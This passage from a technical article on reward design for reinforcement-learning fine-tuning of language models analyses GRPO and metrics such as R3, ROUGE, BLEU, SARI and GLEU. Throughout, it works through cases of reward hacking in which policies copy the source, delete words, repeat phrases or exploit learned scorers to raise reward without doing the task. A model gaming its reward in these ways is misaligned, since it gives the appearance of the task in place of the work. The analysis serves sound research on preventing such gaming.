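Logarithms also cause a problem. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.09. If the model gives a reference token a very low probability, perhaps because the human author had an unusual style, meaningless changes in that probability can therefore dominate the sum.

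Xu and colleagues ranked one group of 16 outputs by hand. In the paper being revised, Section 4, which gives an overview, had been moved earlier, so the paragraph needed adjusting. One rollout worked this out but missed the section numbers, and another gave up. Summed certainty ranked the second above the first because the first had made the token "2" less likely. Over the whole group, the advantages correlated only weakly with quality. This is a single prompt, but it shows how the reward can favour reasoning that doesn't attempt the revision.

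### How R3 weights the reference tokens

R3 gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between the rollouts of a group. In the revised study, the reward of rollout *i* is

r_i = Σ_j w_j · clip(p_ij, λ_low, λ_high), where w_j = e^(ωσ_j) / Σ_k e^(ωσ_k)

Here p_ij is the probability of reference token *j* given the reasoning in rollout *i*, and σ_j is the standard deviation of that probability across the group. The weights add up to 1, and ω controls how strongly they favour tokens with high σ_j. At ω = 0, all tokens count equally.

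The clip function replaces probabilities below a lower bound or above an upper bound with that bound. Xu and colleagues describe tokens whose probabilities stay above about 0.85 or below about 0.05 as mostly uninformative. With bounds at those values, a token whose probability moves between 0.90 and 0.97 no longer affects the comparison.

In the revised experiments on ParaRev, clipping alone raised the win rate against the starting model from 54.3% to 55.1%, and adding the weights raised it to 57.8%. The weighted reward matched the best result of plain average probability in 96 training steps instead of 288. Without additional safeguards, both runs later deteriorated, and the R3 run did so slightly earlier.

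Anyone who implements the formula should check the scale of σ. The standard deviation of a probability cannot be much above 0.5, so at ω = 2, the highest value Xu and colleagues used, the most variable token would get only about 2.7 times the weight of a token whose probability never changes. Yet they report that ω above 4 can concentrate the weight on very few tokens, sometimes just one. In a reference of several hundred tokens, the printed formula would need a much larger ω to do this, which suggests that their code rescales σ first.

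### Reasoning length under the two rewards

In the 2025 experiments, reasoning shrank to fewer than 100 tokens under summed certainty and grew from about 1,000 to over 2,500 under R3. Dilution plausibly explains the shrinkage. If good reasoning barely changes the reward, training does little to preserve it, and a rollout that stops reasoning early may even score higher. The additional tokens under R3 may not have produced the better revisions, since the reward could have separately improved the reasoning's content and increased its length.

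In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) report similar shrinkage. They rewarded the log-probability of the reference answer on mathematics problems and on questions with long answers that no program can check. Reasoning became shorter at first in both settings. Its length recovered in mathematics but stayed at about ten tokens on the long-answer questions, where the models performed about as well as models trained directly on the reference answers without reasoning. Measures that kept the reasoning long made results worse.

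One difference that may matter is that the update Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe also raises the probability of the reference answer directly, so their model can learn the answer without help from the reasoning. Xu and colleagues remove this direct route by treating the certainty score as a fixed number when they compute the update. Reasoning can shrink under other rewards too, as *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports for training on labels with no length limit.

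Longer reasoning may eventually weaken a certainty reward as well. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) finds that as reasoning traces get longer, the probability of the reference answer distinguishes less well between them and the variance of the reward shrinks. R3's weights correct for dilution caused by the length of the reference, so they would not necessarily help if the probabilities of all the tokens stopped varying.

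### Strict and relaxed length control

Xu and colleagues trained on summed certainty twice, once with strict control of output length and once with relaxed control. The strict run had almost the same win rates and output length as the ROUGE run. The relaxed run stayed close to the starting model in length and did slightly better than that model with both judges.

This comparison cannot establish that rigid length limits suppress reasoning. The penalty applied only to the length of the final answer, not to that of the reasoning. Both runs also used summed certainty as the reward, which gives reasoning little support under any length rule. The idea remains a conjecture until someone tests it on this task by holding the reward fixed and varying a limit on the reasoning itself.

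The structure of the reward suggests a different explanation for the strict run. Certainty does not depend on the policy's own answer, and Xu and colleagues prove that such a reward gives the answer tokens no training signal on average for a given piece of reasoning. The length penalty was therefore the only part of the reward that scored the answer directly, and an easy way to produce a paragraph of suitable length is to return the source with few or no changes. The average length of 587 units, against 545 for the source, fits this explanation, but confirming it would require counting the copies.

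If this is right, a length penalty on the answer can encourage copying even when the reward contains no overlap metric. The risk is greatest in revision and correction, where the source already has about the right length.

### ROUGE-L in the revised study

The revised study used a different model, Qwen3-14B, replaced ROUGE-1 with ROUGE-L, and enlarged the ParaRev set to 12,000 samples, with 20% reserved for testing. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared each output with the starting model's output in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Xu and colleagues kept the financial calculations (FinQA) from the 2025 version and added medical questions (RaR-Medicine) and legal contract review (ContractNLI).

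| Reward | ParaRev, win rate (%) | RaR-Medicine, win rate (%) | ContractNLI, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 40.8 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 |
| Scores on written criteria | 55.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| R3 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 |
| R3 with rubric gating | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 |
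| R3 with rubric gating and variance filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 |

ROUGE again made the model worse on paragraph revision. The deficit of 9.2 points is not sampling noise, because chance differences between the roughly 2,400 test paragraphs would move a win rate by only about one point. A second training run could still come out somewhat differently. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor score to a reward that reflects reasoning badly. They don't mention copies in that run, and the main results do not include output lengths. The revised result confirms that quality falls under an overlap reward, but the evidence for copying under ROUGE comes from the 2025 experiment.

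Two features of the evaluation affect how to interpret the deficit. First, Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which for the ROUGE-L run meant the highest overlap. If copying was what raised the score, this checkpoint would also copy the most. An earlier one might have done better. Second, the judge saw the authors' revision and chose the candidate that better reflected its changes while avoiding unnecessary ones. This comparison is stricter than a general judgment of writing quality and, like ROUGE, gives little credit for good changes that the authors did not make.

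ROUGE-L training helped on contracts. The task was to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 fixed statements, and to give the supporting evidence in a structured format. ROUGE-L training raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three decisions, from 68.1 to 73.4. This score measures correct classification, not word overlap. There are few acceptable ways to write such an answer, so matching the reference is a much better sign of correctness here than in revision. But R3 alone gained more than twice as much over the starting model.

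FinQA had no ROUGE run. Its answers average six tokens and a program can check them, so the baseline used correctness as the reward. That baseline scored 69.0%, slightly higher than the R3 version with the variance filter, which scored 68.4%. The starting model scored 58.1%.

### Unchanged paragraphs under R3

The revised study also reports that R3 can lead to copying. In one ParaRev run with R3 as the only reward, the model stopped revising while its reward remained high. After a short period of exploration, its rollouts lost almost all their variety, which is known as entropy collapse.

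Xu and colleagues explain that when the policy does not find effective edits, it maximizes its certainty about the reference by leaving the paragraph unchanged. For example, suppose that 90 of 100 reference tokens also occur in the source. After reasoning that plans a wrong edit, the model gives each shared token a probability of 0.80 and each of the other 10 a probability of 0.20. After reasoning that plans no edit, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

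With clipping at 0.85, the second kind of reasoning gains 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 on the shared tokens and loses 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 on the changed ones. It gets the higher reward unless the changed tokens are weighted more than three times as heavily as the shared ones. Reasoning that finds the right edits could get a higher reward than either, but the policy has to produce it often enough. This condition is similar to the copying threshold for overlap metrics. The final answer follows from the reasoning, so reasoning that recommends no change tends to produce an unchanged paragraph.

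### Rubric gating and the variance filter

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues check the final answers against a rubric of up to ten yes-or-no criteria. The frozen starting model writes the rubric for each prompt from the task and the reference, and later judges the rollouts by it. The results only determine whether the trainer uses a rollout group or skips it for that step. R3 still determines the advantages within an accepted group.

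A group of rollouts must meet two conditions. Every criterion must be met by at least one rollout, and each of the top 25% of rollouts by R3 score must meet at least 60% of the criteria. In a group of 16, the second condition applies to four rollouts. A group of unchanged paragraphs fails the first condition if the source paragraph misses any criterion.

Gating raised the ParaRev win rate from 57.8% to 61.6%. Using graded scores on written criteria as the entire reward gave 55.9%, so combining the two signals worked better than using either alone. Gating helped little on contracts, where Xu and colleagues found it hard to express the important properties as criteria. On ParaRev, the trainer rejected fewer groups as training went on, which suggests that more groups met the criteria.

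The variance filter is a separate safeguard. It takes the 10% of reference tokens whose probabilities vary most across a group and skips the group if even these vary too little, since GRPO would otherwise turn tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Xu and colleagues also filtered by variance before training and kept only about 18% of the ParaRev prompts, mostly those with the highest variance. Training on unfiltered datasets led to collapse. Together, gating and the filter brought the win rate to 63.7%.

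Xu and colleagues do not report how many copies remained after gating, and the published conditions would allow some to pass. Suppose the source paragraph already meets seven of ten criteria, for instance because those seven concern facts that the revision kept. Sixteen copies would fail the first condition, but fifteen copies and one revision that meets the other three criteria would pass it. The copies would also pass the second condition, since each meets 70% of the criteria. If R3 then ranks the copies above the revision, the update reinforces copying.

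Xu and colleagues verify that the reference meets every criterion, but they don't describe checking the source. A designer can score the unchanged source with the same rubric before training. If the source meets every criterion for a prompt, the gate cannot reject copies of it, and the rubric needs at least one criterion that only a revised paragraph can meet.

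## Choosing a reward that does not favour copying

R3's rubric gate rejects bad groups of rollouts after the reward has scored them. A designer can instead change the reward so that an unchanged copy no longer scores well. Most methods for this come from text simplification and grammar correction, where a good output keeps most of the source. Each method makes copying less attractive but rewards some other shortcut.

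### Comparing the output with the source

ROUGE and BLEU ignore the source, so a word that the policy merely kept earns as much as a word it had to find. iBLEU, GLEU and SARI use the source as well. To see how much this helps, take a source sentence of ten words:

*the physician will examine her child again on monday morning*

The reference replaces "physician" with "doctor" and keeps everything else. A third text, the missed edit, keeps "physician" and changes "child" to "kid". An unchanged copy shares nine of ten words with the reference, seven of nine word pairs, six of eight triples and five of seven four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 0.78.

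iBLEU subtracts a share of the output's similarity to the source:

iBLEU = α × BLEU(output, reference) − (1 − α) × BLEU(output, source)

*A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2017) sets α to 0.9. The copy then scores 0.9 × 0.78 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.60.

GLEU lowers BLEU's precision for every word sequence that the output shares with the source but not with the reference. Nine of the copy's ten words match the reference, and GLEU subtracts one for "physician", which is in the source but not the reference, so the single-word precision is (9 − 1)/10. The precisions for sequences of two, three and four words are 5/9, 4/8 and 3/7, and the geometric mean of all four precisions is 0.56.

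SARI is the average of three F1 scores, for the word sequences that the output added, kept and deleted. Each score compares the output's changes with the reference's. The copy adds and deletes nothing, so it gets zero for both. It gets 0.88 for keeping, so its SARI is 0.88/3, or 0.29.

The last column below gives the copying threshold. It is calculated as in the paragraph example, with the reference as the good edit and the missed edit as the bad one.

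| Metric | Unchanged copy | Missed edit | Reference | Edits that must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 64% |
| iBLEU | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 59% |
| GLEU | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 56% |
| SARI | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 12% |

iBLEU and GLEU hardly change the threshold. iBLEU takes 0.10 from the copy, but it also takes 0.07 from the missed edit, which is still very similar to the source. GLEU penalizes the missed edit even more than the copy. Only SARI makes editing worthwhile for a policy that usually fails, because two thirds of the score are out of a copy's reach.

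The copy's SARI and the threshold both depend on how the software scores deletion precision for an output that deletes nothing, since that precision is 0/0. If the software returns 1 instead of 0, the copy's SARI rises to 0.63 and the threshold rises to 53%. A designer should therefore score a copy with the same library that the trainer will use.

Zhang and colleagues measured all three scores on sentences from Wikipedia, with the matching sentences from Simple English Wikipedia as references. The unchanged Wikipedia sentences scored 28.2 on BLEU, 15.4 on iBLEU and 13.6 on SARI, each out of 100. A neural translation model that returned 30 of 120 sentences unchanged scored lower than this on BLEU (25.5), slightly higher on iBLEU (16.3) and more than twice as high on SARI (33.2).

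A smaller α would penalize copies more, but the policy could then raise its reward by writing nonsense. With α at 0.7, the unchanged Wikipedia sentences would score about −10, while text that shares no words with either the source or the reference would score zero.

### What SARI rewards instead

A program that only replaced difficult words with simpler synonyms got the highest SARI score, 46.3, of any system Zhang and colleagues tested. It did not correct the surrounding grammar, and in one sentence it wrote "a important country location". Evaluators rated its grammar lower than that of the neural translation model, whose SARI score was 13 points lower.

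Deletion is an even easier way to raise SARI. In *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Lapata (2017) trained a small neural network on a reward with three parts: SARI, similarity of meaning to the source, and fluency as measured with a language model. They chose SARI, which had the largest weight, because ordinary training on example pairs produced a model that often repeated the source or made only trivial changes. In Newsela, their news dataset, 73% of the words in the simplified sentences came from the source, compared with 83% in the Wikipedia datasets.

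The evaluation on Newsela included a count of the edits per sentence and human ratings of the outputs on a five-point scale. Hybrid is an older system that uses a grammatical analysis to split sentences and delete parts of them.

| System | SARI | Words deleted | Words substituted | Fluency | Simplicity | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.1 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 3.63 | 2.56 | 3.06 |
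| Reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 3.65 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| Hybrid | 30.0 | 10.2 | 0.1 | 2.70 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Human reference | – | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.90 | 3.42 | 3.38 |

Reinforcement learning reduced copying, and people found the results simpler and just as fluent. But the additional edits were all deletions, and the model substituted fewer words than before. These changes were larger in Hybrid, which had the highest SARI score and the lowest overall rating.

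A rough calculation shows why SARI rewards deletion. The Newsela source sentences have about 23 words and the references keep about nine of them, or 40%, so there is about a 60% chance that the reference also removed a word deleted at random. On the single-word part of SARI, deleting half of the words at random would score about 0.33, and copying the sentence would score about 0.19. So the baseline that cuts off the last 20% of each sentence is as useful a test for SARI as for BLEU.

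The other two parts of Zhang and Lapata's reward probably limited this effect, though they report no run without those parts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* that ungrammatical or irrelevant text can get a good SARI score because the metric rewards deletion. When they selected a model by SARI, they also required a minimum BLEU score.

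### Grammar correction trained on GLEU

An early run with GLEU as the reward succeeded despite GLEU's high threshold. In *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017) sampled 20 corrections per sentence and based the update on each one's GLEU score minus the average of the 20. On 747 test sentences with four references each, the unchanged source scored 40.5 GLEU, a model with ordinary training 52.8, and the reinforcement learning model 54.0. People also preferred the reinforcement learning model in a blind ranking, though it ranked much closer to the ordinary model than to human corrections.

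The starting model helps explain the result. The fully trained ordinary model's corrections scored 12 points above the unchanged source, and the starting model's corrections probably also scored well above it before reinforcement learning began. Copying would therefore have lowered the policy's reward on average. Sakaguchi and colleagues do not report how many sentences the policy left unchanged.

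The GLEU reward did not stop the model from changing the meaning of sentences. In a sentence that begins "Fish firming uses the lots of special products", the trained model changed the subject to "Fish shops". The reference had kept "Fish firming", so the change lost a match, but GLEU penalises it no more than any other wrong word.

Sakaguchi and colleagues print a GLEU weight of 1/n for sequences of n words, whereas BLEU uses 1/4 for every length. The 1/n is probably a misprint, but using it would lower the copy's score in the example from 0.56 to 0.38, so the weights are worth checking before implementing GLEU from this work.

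### Subtracting a penalty for exact copies

A more direct method is to check whether the output equals the source and subtract a fixed amount if it does. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, did this with GRPO and a model of seven billion parameters, IberianLLM. Their reward is

R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) × P_len

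P_copy is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source and the reference is not, and 0 otherwise. If a copy gets no credit for deletion, its SARI cannot exceed 0.33, so the penalty always reduces its reward to zero. In the physician example, the missed edit still earns 0.20. Any edit with some overlap therefore earns more than an exact copy, and the threshold disappears.

The penalty applies only to exact copies. If the policy returns the physician sentence with "now" added at the end, SARI stays at 0.29, because the kept word sequences are the same and the added word matches nothing. This output is not penalised, so it scores higher than the missed edit. A designer could extend the penalty to outputs within one or two words of the source, but this would also punish correct edits that need only one changed word.

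The length factor P_len addresses a different problem, overlong output. Before training, IberianLLM often failed to produce its end-of-text token and kept writing until it reached the maximum length. These outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs with the excess cut off, because the extra text gave more chances to match words that the reference had added or kept. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues did not penalise outputs that exceeded the reference by five words or fewer. For longer outputs, they multiplied the reward by e^(−4 × excess/reference length). With a reference of 20 words, an excess of five words leaves the reward unchanged and an excess of six cuts it by 70%. P_len does not penalise outputs that are too short, although SARI rewards deletion.

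The length factor worked, as the share of outputs that triggered it fell from almost half at the start of training to between 0 and 5% later. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues trained one model on English simplifications, one on their Catalan translations and one on their Spanish translations, then tested all three on Catalan.

| Training data | Translated test set (SARI) | Expert simplifications (SARI) |
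|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.8 | 43.3 |
| English | 50.4 | 44.5 |
| Catalan translation | 50.4 | 42.8 |
| Spanish translation | 49.8 | 42.5 |

On the expert simplifications, only the gain from English training was statistically significant. The scores on the translated test set are less reliable, because a source sentence could appear in both training and test data with different references. Each row reports a single run, and SARI was both the reward and the test metric. There were no human ratings.

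It is unknown how much the copy penalty contributed, since the main results include neither a copy rate nor a run without the penalty. Before training, Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues also removed pairs whose reference was almost identical to the source, which by itself makes copying less rewarding.

### A separate reward for each outcome

In grammar correction, the right answer for a sentence with no errors is the sentence itself, so penalising every copy would be wrong. In *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on Chinese sentences with a fixed reward for each outcome.

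| Sentence | What the policy did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Left it unchanged | 4.0 |
| Correct | Changed it | −0.1 |
| Faulty | Corrected it | 2.1 |
| Faulty | Changed it, but still wrong | 0.1 |
| Faulty | Left it unchanged | −0.05 |

The value of 4.0 comes from their formula. Their text states that they tried 4 and 6 for this outcome and chose 6.

With these rewards, a policy that never changes anything can still do well if many of the sentences are correct. Let c be the share of correct sentences. Leaving everything unchanged earns 4c − 0.05(1 − c) on average. Now suppose that another policy changes every faulty sentence, corrects a fraction f of them, and wrongly changes a fraction a of the correct ones. It earns

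c(4 − 4.1a) + (1 − c)(0.1 + 2f)

Changing nothing earns more when

c > (0.15 + 2f) / (0.15 + 2f + 4.1a)

If the reward for preserving a correct sentence is 6, the 4.1 becomes 6.1. The last two columns show the share of correct sentences above which changing nothing earns more reward.

| Faulty sentences corrected (f) | Correct sentences changed (a) | Reward of 4 | Reward of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
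| 30% | 20% | 48% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 58% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% | 34% | 26% |

In the training set, 45.7% of the sentences were correct. A policy with f at 30% and a at 20% would do slightly better than one that changes nothing if the reward is 4, and worse if it is 6. The policy in the last row changes every sentence, and would earn less than one that changes nothing even if it corrected every error.

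These averages determine the shape of the reward curve and which checkpoint has the highest mean reward, but they don't determine GRPO's updates, which compare rollouts of the same sentence. If the sentence is faulty, leaving it unchanged gets the lowest reward of the three possible outcomes, so the update discourages copying whenever the group contains any other outcome. Copying can still spread from correct sentences to faulty ones, because the policy has to tell the two apart.

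GRPO also removes most of the difference between a reward of 4 and a reward of 6. If 12 of 16 rollouts preserve a correct sentence and 4 change it, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 with either reward. Li and colleagues report a better test score with 6 but give no figures. Their total reward also includes small amounts for correct formatting, which have less influence when added to 6 than to 4. The two runs may also have differed by chance.

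The reward of 0.1 for a failed correction encourages unnecessary changes for the same reason. If 12 of 16 rollouts leave a faulty sentence unchanged and the other 4 change it wrongly, the wrong changes get an advantage of +1.73. The groups for correct sentences have to counteract this, so the training data needs both correct and faulty sentences. A valid correction also counts as failed if it is missing from the list of accepted answers.

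The model kept editing after reinforcement learning. On the main test set, reinforcement learning raised the precision of the corrections from 58.0% to 60.7% and their recall from 46.2% to 47.0%. A model that changed nothing would have a recall of zero. On a second test set, where 95.6% of the sentences contain errors, precision rose from 47.9% to 62.0% and recall from 41.7% to 47.9%. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues had trained the model on examples with written reasoning, so it could already correct many errors.

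### Requiring enough similarity

Some tasks need a reward for staying close to the source so that the policy does not change the meaning. If this reward keeps rising until the output equals the source, every edit lowers the reward. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, when they trained a model to rewrite English texts so that translation programs would handle them badly. Their first reward kept rising as the similarity between source and rewrite approached 1. The model made only minimal edits, and training collapsed earlier. They do not give figures for that version.

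They replaced it with a threshold. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes the similarity of the two lists. A rewrite earns +0.5 if the similarity is at least 0.70 and −0.5 otherwise. This term has a weight of 0.8 in the total reward, and the main term has a weight of 1. The main term is five times the drop in predicted translation quality, limited to between −2 and 2.

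These weights show why the first version favoured small edits. If it had used the similarity itself as the reward, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.80 would have scored 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 less than a copy, and it would have needed a quality drop of 0.032 to break even. According to Zogaj and colleagues, differences in quality are usually small, especially early in training. With the threshold, the same rewrite loses nothing, so any drop in predicted quality puts it ahead of the copy if its grammar and length are as good.

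With the threshold, average translation quality on the 2025 test texts fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while the untrained model's rewrites scored 0.64. The rewrites contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals. The 2025 texts were also the training data, but Zogaj and colleagues report that the effect carried over to test sets from earlier years.

The threshold did not keep the model from repeating itself. The most common word pair in the rewrites was "go to" at step 2,000, with 30 occurrences, and "high high" at step 3,500, with 1,965. Zogaj and colleagues therefore selected an earlier checkpoint by monitoring word pairs, grammar and naturalness as well as translation quality. A designer who uses a similarity threshold needs such a check because every output above the threshold receives the same reward.

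### Learned scorers

A trained model can recognize a paraphrase that ROUGE and BLEU would miss. PrefBERT, introduced in 2025, is a small model trained on human ratings to score long answers against a reference. Its developers report better results from using it as the reward than from using ROUGE-L. They designed it for open-ended answers, so these results are weak evidence that it would work for revision, where the source means nearly the same as the reference.

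A scorer that recognises paraphrases solves the problem of "employ" and "use", but it can leave the gap between a copy and a good edit as small as before. In the Catalan study, Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues selected their training pairs with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, and kept those in which source and reference scored between 0.7 and 0.9. If BLEURT had been the reward, an unchanged copy would therefore have earned roughly that much on every prompt.

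A policy can also exploit weaknesses in learned scorers. Zogaj and colleagues trained one version of their rewriter on Sentinel, a model that estimates from the source text alone how hard it is to translate. The rewrites scored as harder than the originals on Sentinel, but measured translation quality rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. An index of reading difficulty based on long words rose from 3.5 to 21.6, so the policy apparently learned to write complicated text that translation programs could handle. The best version based its reward on the average quality of two programs' translations, which is harder to exploit through a weakness in one program.

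### BLEU as a reward for general instructions

Despite these problems with overlap metrics, plain BLEU worked well in a recent study of general instruction following. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tested how often BLEU agreed with people. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and generated references with other language models. With five references, BLEU picked the user's preferred answer in 74.2% of cases. The rates were 76.7% and 77.6% for two learned reward models, and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

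The references had to be good and of suitable length. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72% agreement, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers, gave only 69.5%.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, they chose the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The figures below are averages over four benchmarks on which another language model judged the answers.

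| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Example answers, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Example answers, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward came close to using the reward model on two of the models and fell 2.4 points short on the third. A random reward gave little or no improvement, so the gains came from the information in BLEU. But ordinary training on the same reference answers did as well or better for the same number of steps, which weakens the case for using reinforcement learning here.

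Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which version had written which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good as that of the version trained on the reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in favour of BLEU. The BLEU-trained version's answers did not collapse in length either, averaging 686 tokens compared with 554 after training on the reward model.

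### Whether the missing source explains the result

One explanation for the difference from paragraph revision is that a typical instruction contains no text that would be nearly correct as an answer. The lengths support this, since prompts in the pool averaged 80 tokens and the references that Chang and colleagues collected from Claude averaged 300. At these average lengths, BLEU's brevity penalty would limit a copied prompt's score to e^(1 − 300/80), or 0.06, even if every word sequence matched. An unchanged paragraph in the revision task is about the right length and avoids this penalty.

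Prompt selection may also have helped. The starting model's answer to a prompt asking for a small revision would probably share many words with the reference and get a high BLEU score, so the selection would tend to exclude such prompts. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on those with the lowest initial scores raised the larger Qwen model's average to 45.3, while training on those with the highest lowered it to 33.4, below the starting model's. One would expect this if BLEU becomes a poor guide once outputs are close to the reference. It doesn't prove copying, because a prompt can also have a high initial score when its answer is short or easy to predict.

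The models in the paragraph-revision experiments also differed from Chang and colleagues' main models in writing out their reasoning before answering. When Chang and colleagues required reasoning, the average fell from 45.3 to 38.6, although they also halved the batch size and doubled the length limit for that run. BLEU may therefore be a weak reward for reasoning even where there is nothing to copy.

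Chang and colleagues did not test for copying, and only 132 of the roughly 18,200 conversations they classified were editing requests. A direct test would train the same model twice with BLEU as the reward, once on editing requests and once on open questions with references of similar quality. It would then count the outputs that match text supplied in the prompt. If copying appeared only in the run on editing requests, the lack of source text to copy would be the likely reason BLEU succeeded.

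## Enforcing a hard token limit

A hard token limit shortens outputs even when the reward has no length term, because a rollout that would exceed the limit is normally cut off before its final answer and receives zero reward. The effect on quality depends on what the policy can finish within the limit.

### How a cutoff can favour a worse method

Suppose the policy has two ways to solve a problem. A full method works through every step and is right 90% of the time, but it finishes within the limit in only 30% of runs. A short guess always finishes and is right 35% of the time. If long and short runs of the full method are equally accurate, its average reward is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, while the guess averages 0.35. Training therefore reinforces the guess, although the full method would be right far more often without the limit.

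In a large GRPO group split equally between the full method and the guess, the mean reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46. A correct answer gets an advantage of +1.49 whichever method produced it, and every other rollout gets −0.67. The methods differ only in how often they fail, so the average advantage is −0.09 for the full method and +0.09 for the guess. This difference is small, but it favors the guess at every step.

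The full method earns more than the guess once it finishes in more than 39% of runs (0.35/0.90). Raising the limit or writing the method more briefly can achieve this. If the policy sometimes leaves out repeated checks, and these shorter solutions finish in 70% of runs and are right 85% of the time when they finish, they earn an average of 0.60, more than either the guess or the full method. The same limit then reinforces concise reasoning instead of guessing, provided that the starting model produces such solutions often enough for training to find them.

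The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) states that when cut-off rollouts receive zero reward, the expected reward on a problem is the probability of finishing multiplied by the accuracy of the finished rollouts. Training can therefore increase the reward by raising either factor. When the Skywork developers trained a 7B mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off roughly 40% of rollouts at first. During the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose because more rollouts finished, while accuracy among the finished ones fell sharply.

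That fall does not prove the policy had switched to worse methods. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts finish and 48 of them are right, which is 80%. If 30 more then finish, mostly on harder problems, and 12 of those are right, accuracy among finished rollouts drops to 60/90, or 67%, even though no answer has got worse. A later test suggests the shortening did little harm. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model scored about as well as its starting model on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, though its average output had shrunk from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens.

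### Problems that no rollout finishes

If every rollout in a group reaches the limit, the rewards are all equal, so the policy learns nothing from that problem, not even to write less.

A problem that the policy very rarely finishes is almost as uninformative. If the full method finishes in 2% of runs and is right in 90% of those, a rollout succeeds with probability 0.018, and 75% of groups of 16 contain no success. When a group contains a single success, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, so a hard problem contributes rare, large updates based on one sample. Problems with short solutions contribute at almost every step until the policy solves them every time, so training increasingly favours them.

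*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such groups are. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, all 16 rollouts earned zero for nearly half of the prompts at the start of training, mainly because the rollouts ran past the limit. A designer can make the same count before training by sampling from the starting model at several limits.

### Zero reward, negative reward and masking

A trainer can give a cut-off rollout a reward of zero, give it a negative reward, or leave it out of the update, which is called masking or overlong filtering. To mask cut-off rollouts, the trainer can either drop them before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, or include them in that calculation and then set their advantages to zero.

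Suppose that a group of eight contains two correct answers, two wrong answers and four cut-off rollouts.

| Treatment of cut-off rollouts | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each cut-off rollout | Sum for the four finished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +2.31 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +3.62 |
| Masked after computing advantages | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | +2.31 |
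| Masked before computing advantages | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how strongly the update favours finishing, whether the answer is right or wrong. A reward of 0 treats running out of tokens like a wrong answer. A reward of −1 increases the pressure to finish, but it also gives wrong answers a positive advantage, so the policy learns to give any answer rather than none.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses −1 because about 10% of outputs in early experiments repeated themselves until they became abnormally long. To stop the reward from reinforcing wrong answers, the paper caps the advantage of every wrong answer at zero. It combines this cap with several other changes, so the final results do not isolate the cap's effect.

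Masking is meant to avoid discouraging sound reasoning merely because it was long. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open-source training system, reports that masking made training considerably more stable and raised accuracy on AIME problems. But masking before the advantages are computed removes any net pressure to finish. In the example with two methods, the full method would be right in 90% of the rollouts left after masking and the guess in 35%, so training would reinforce the full method even though 70% of its rollouts never reach an answer.

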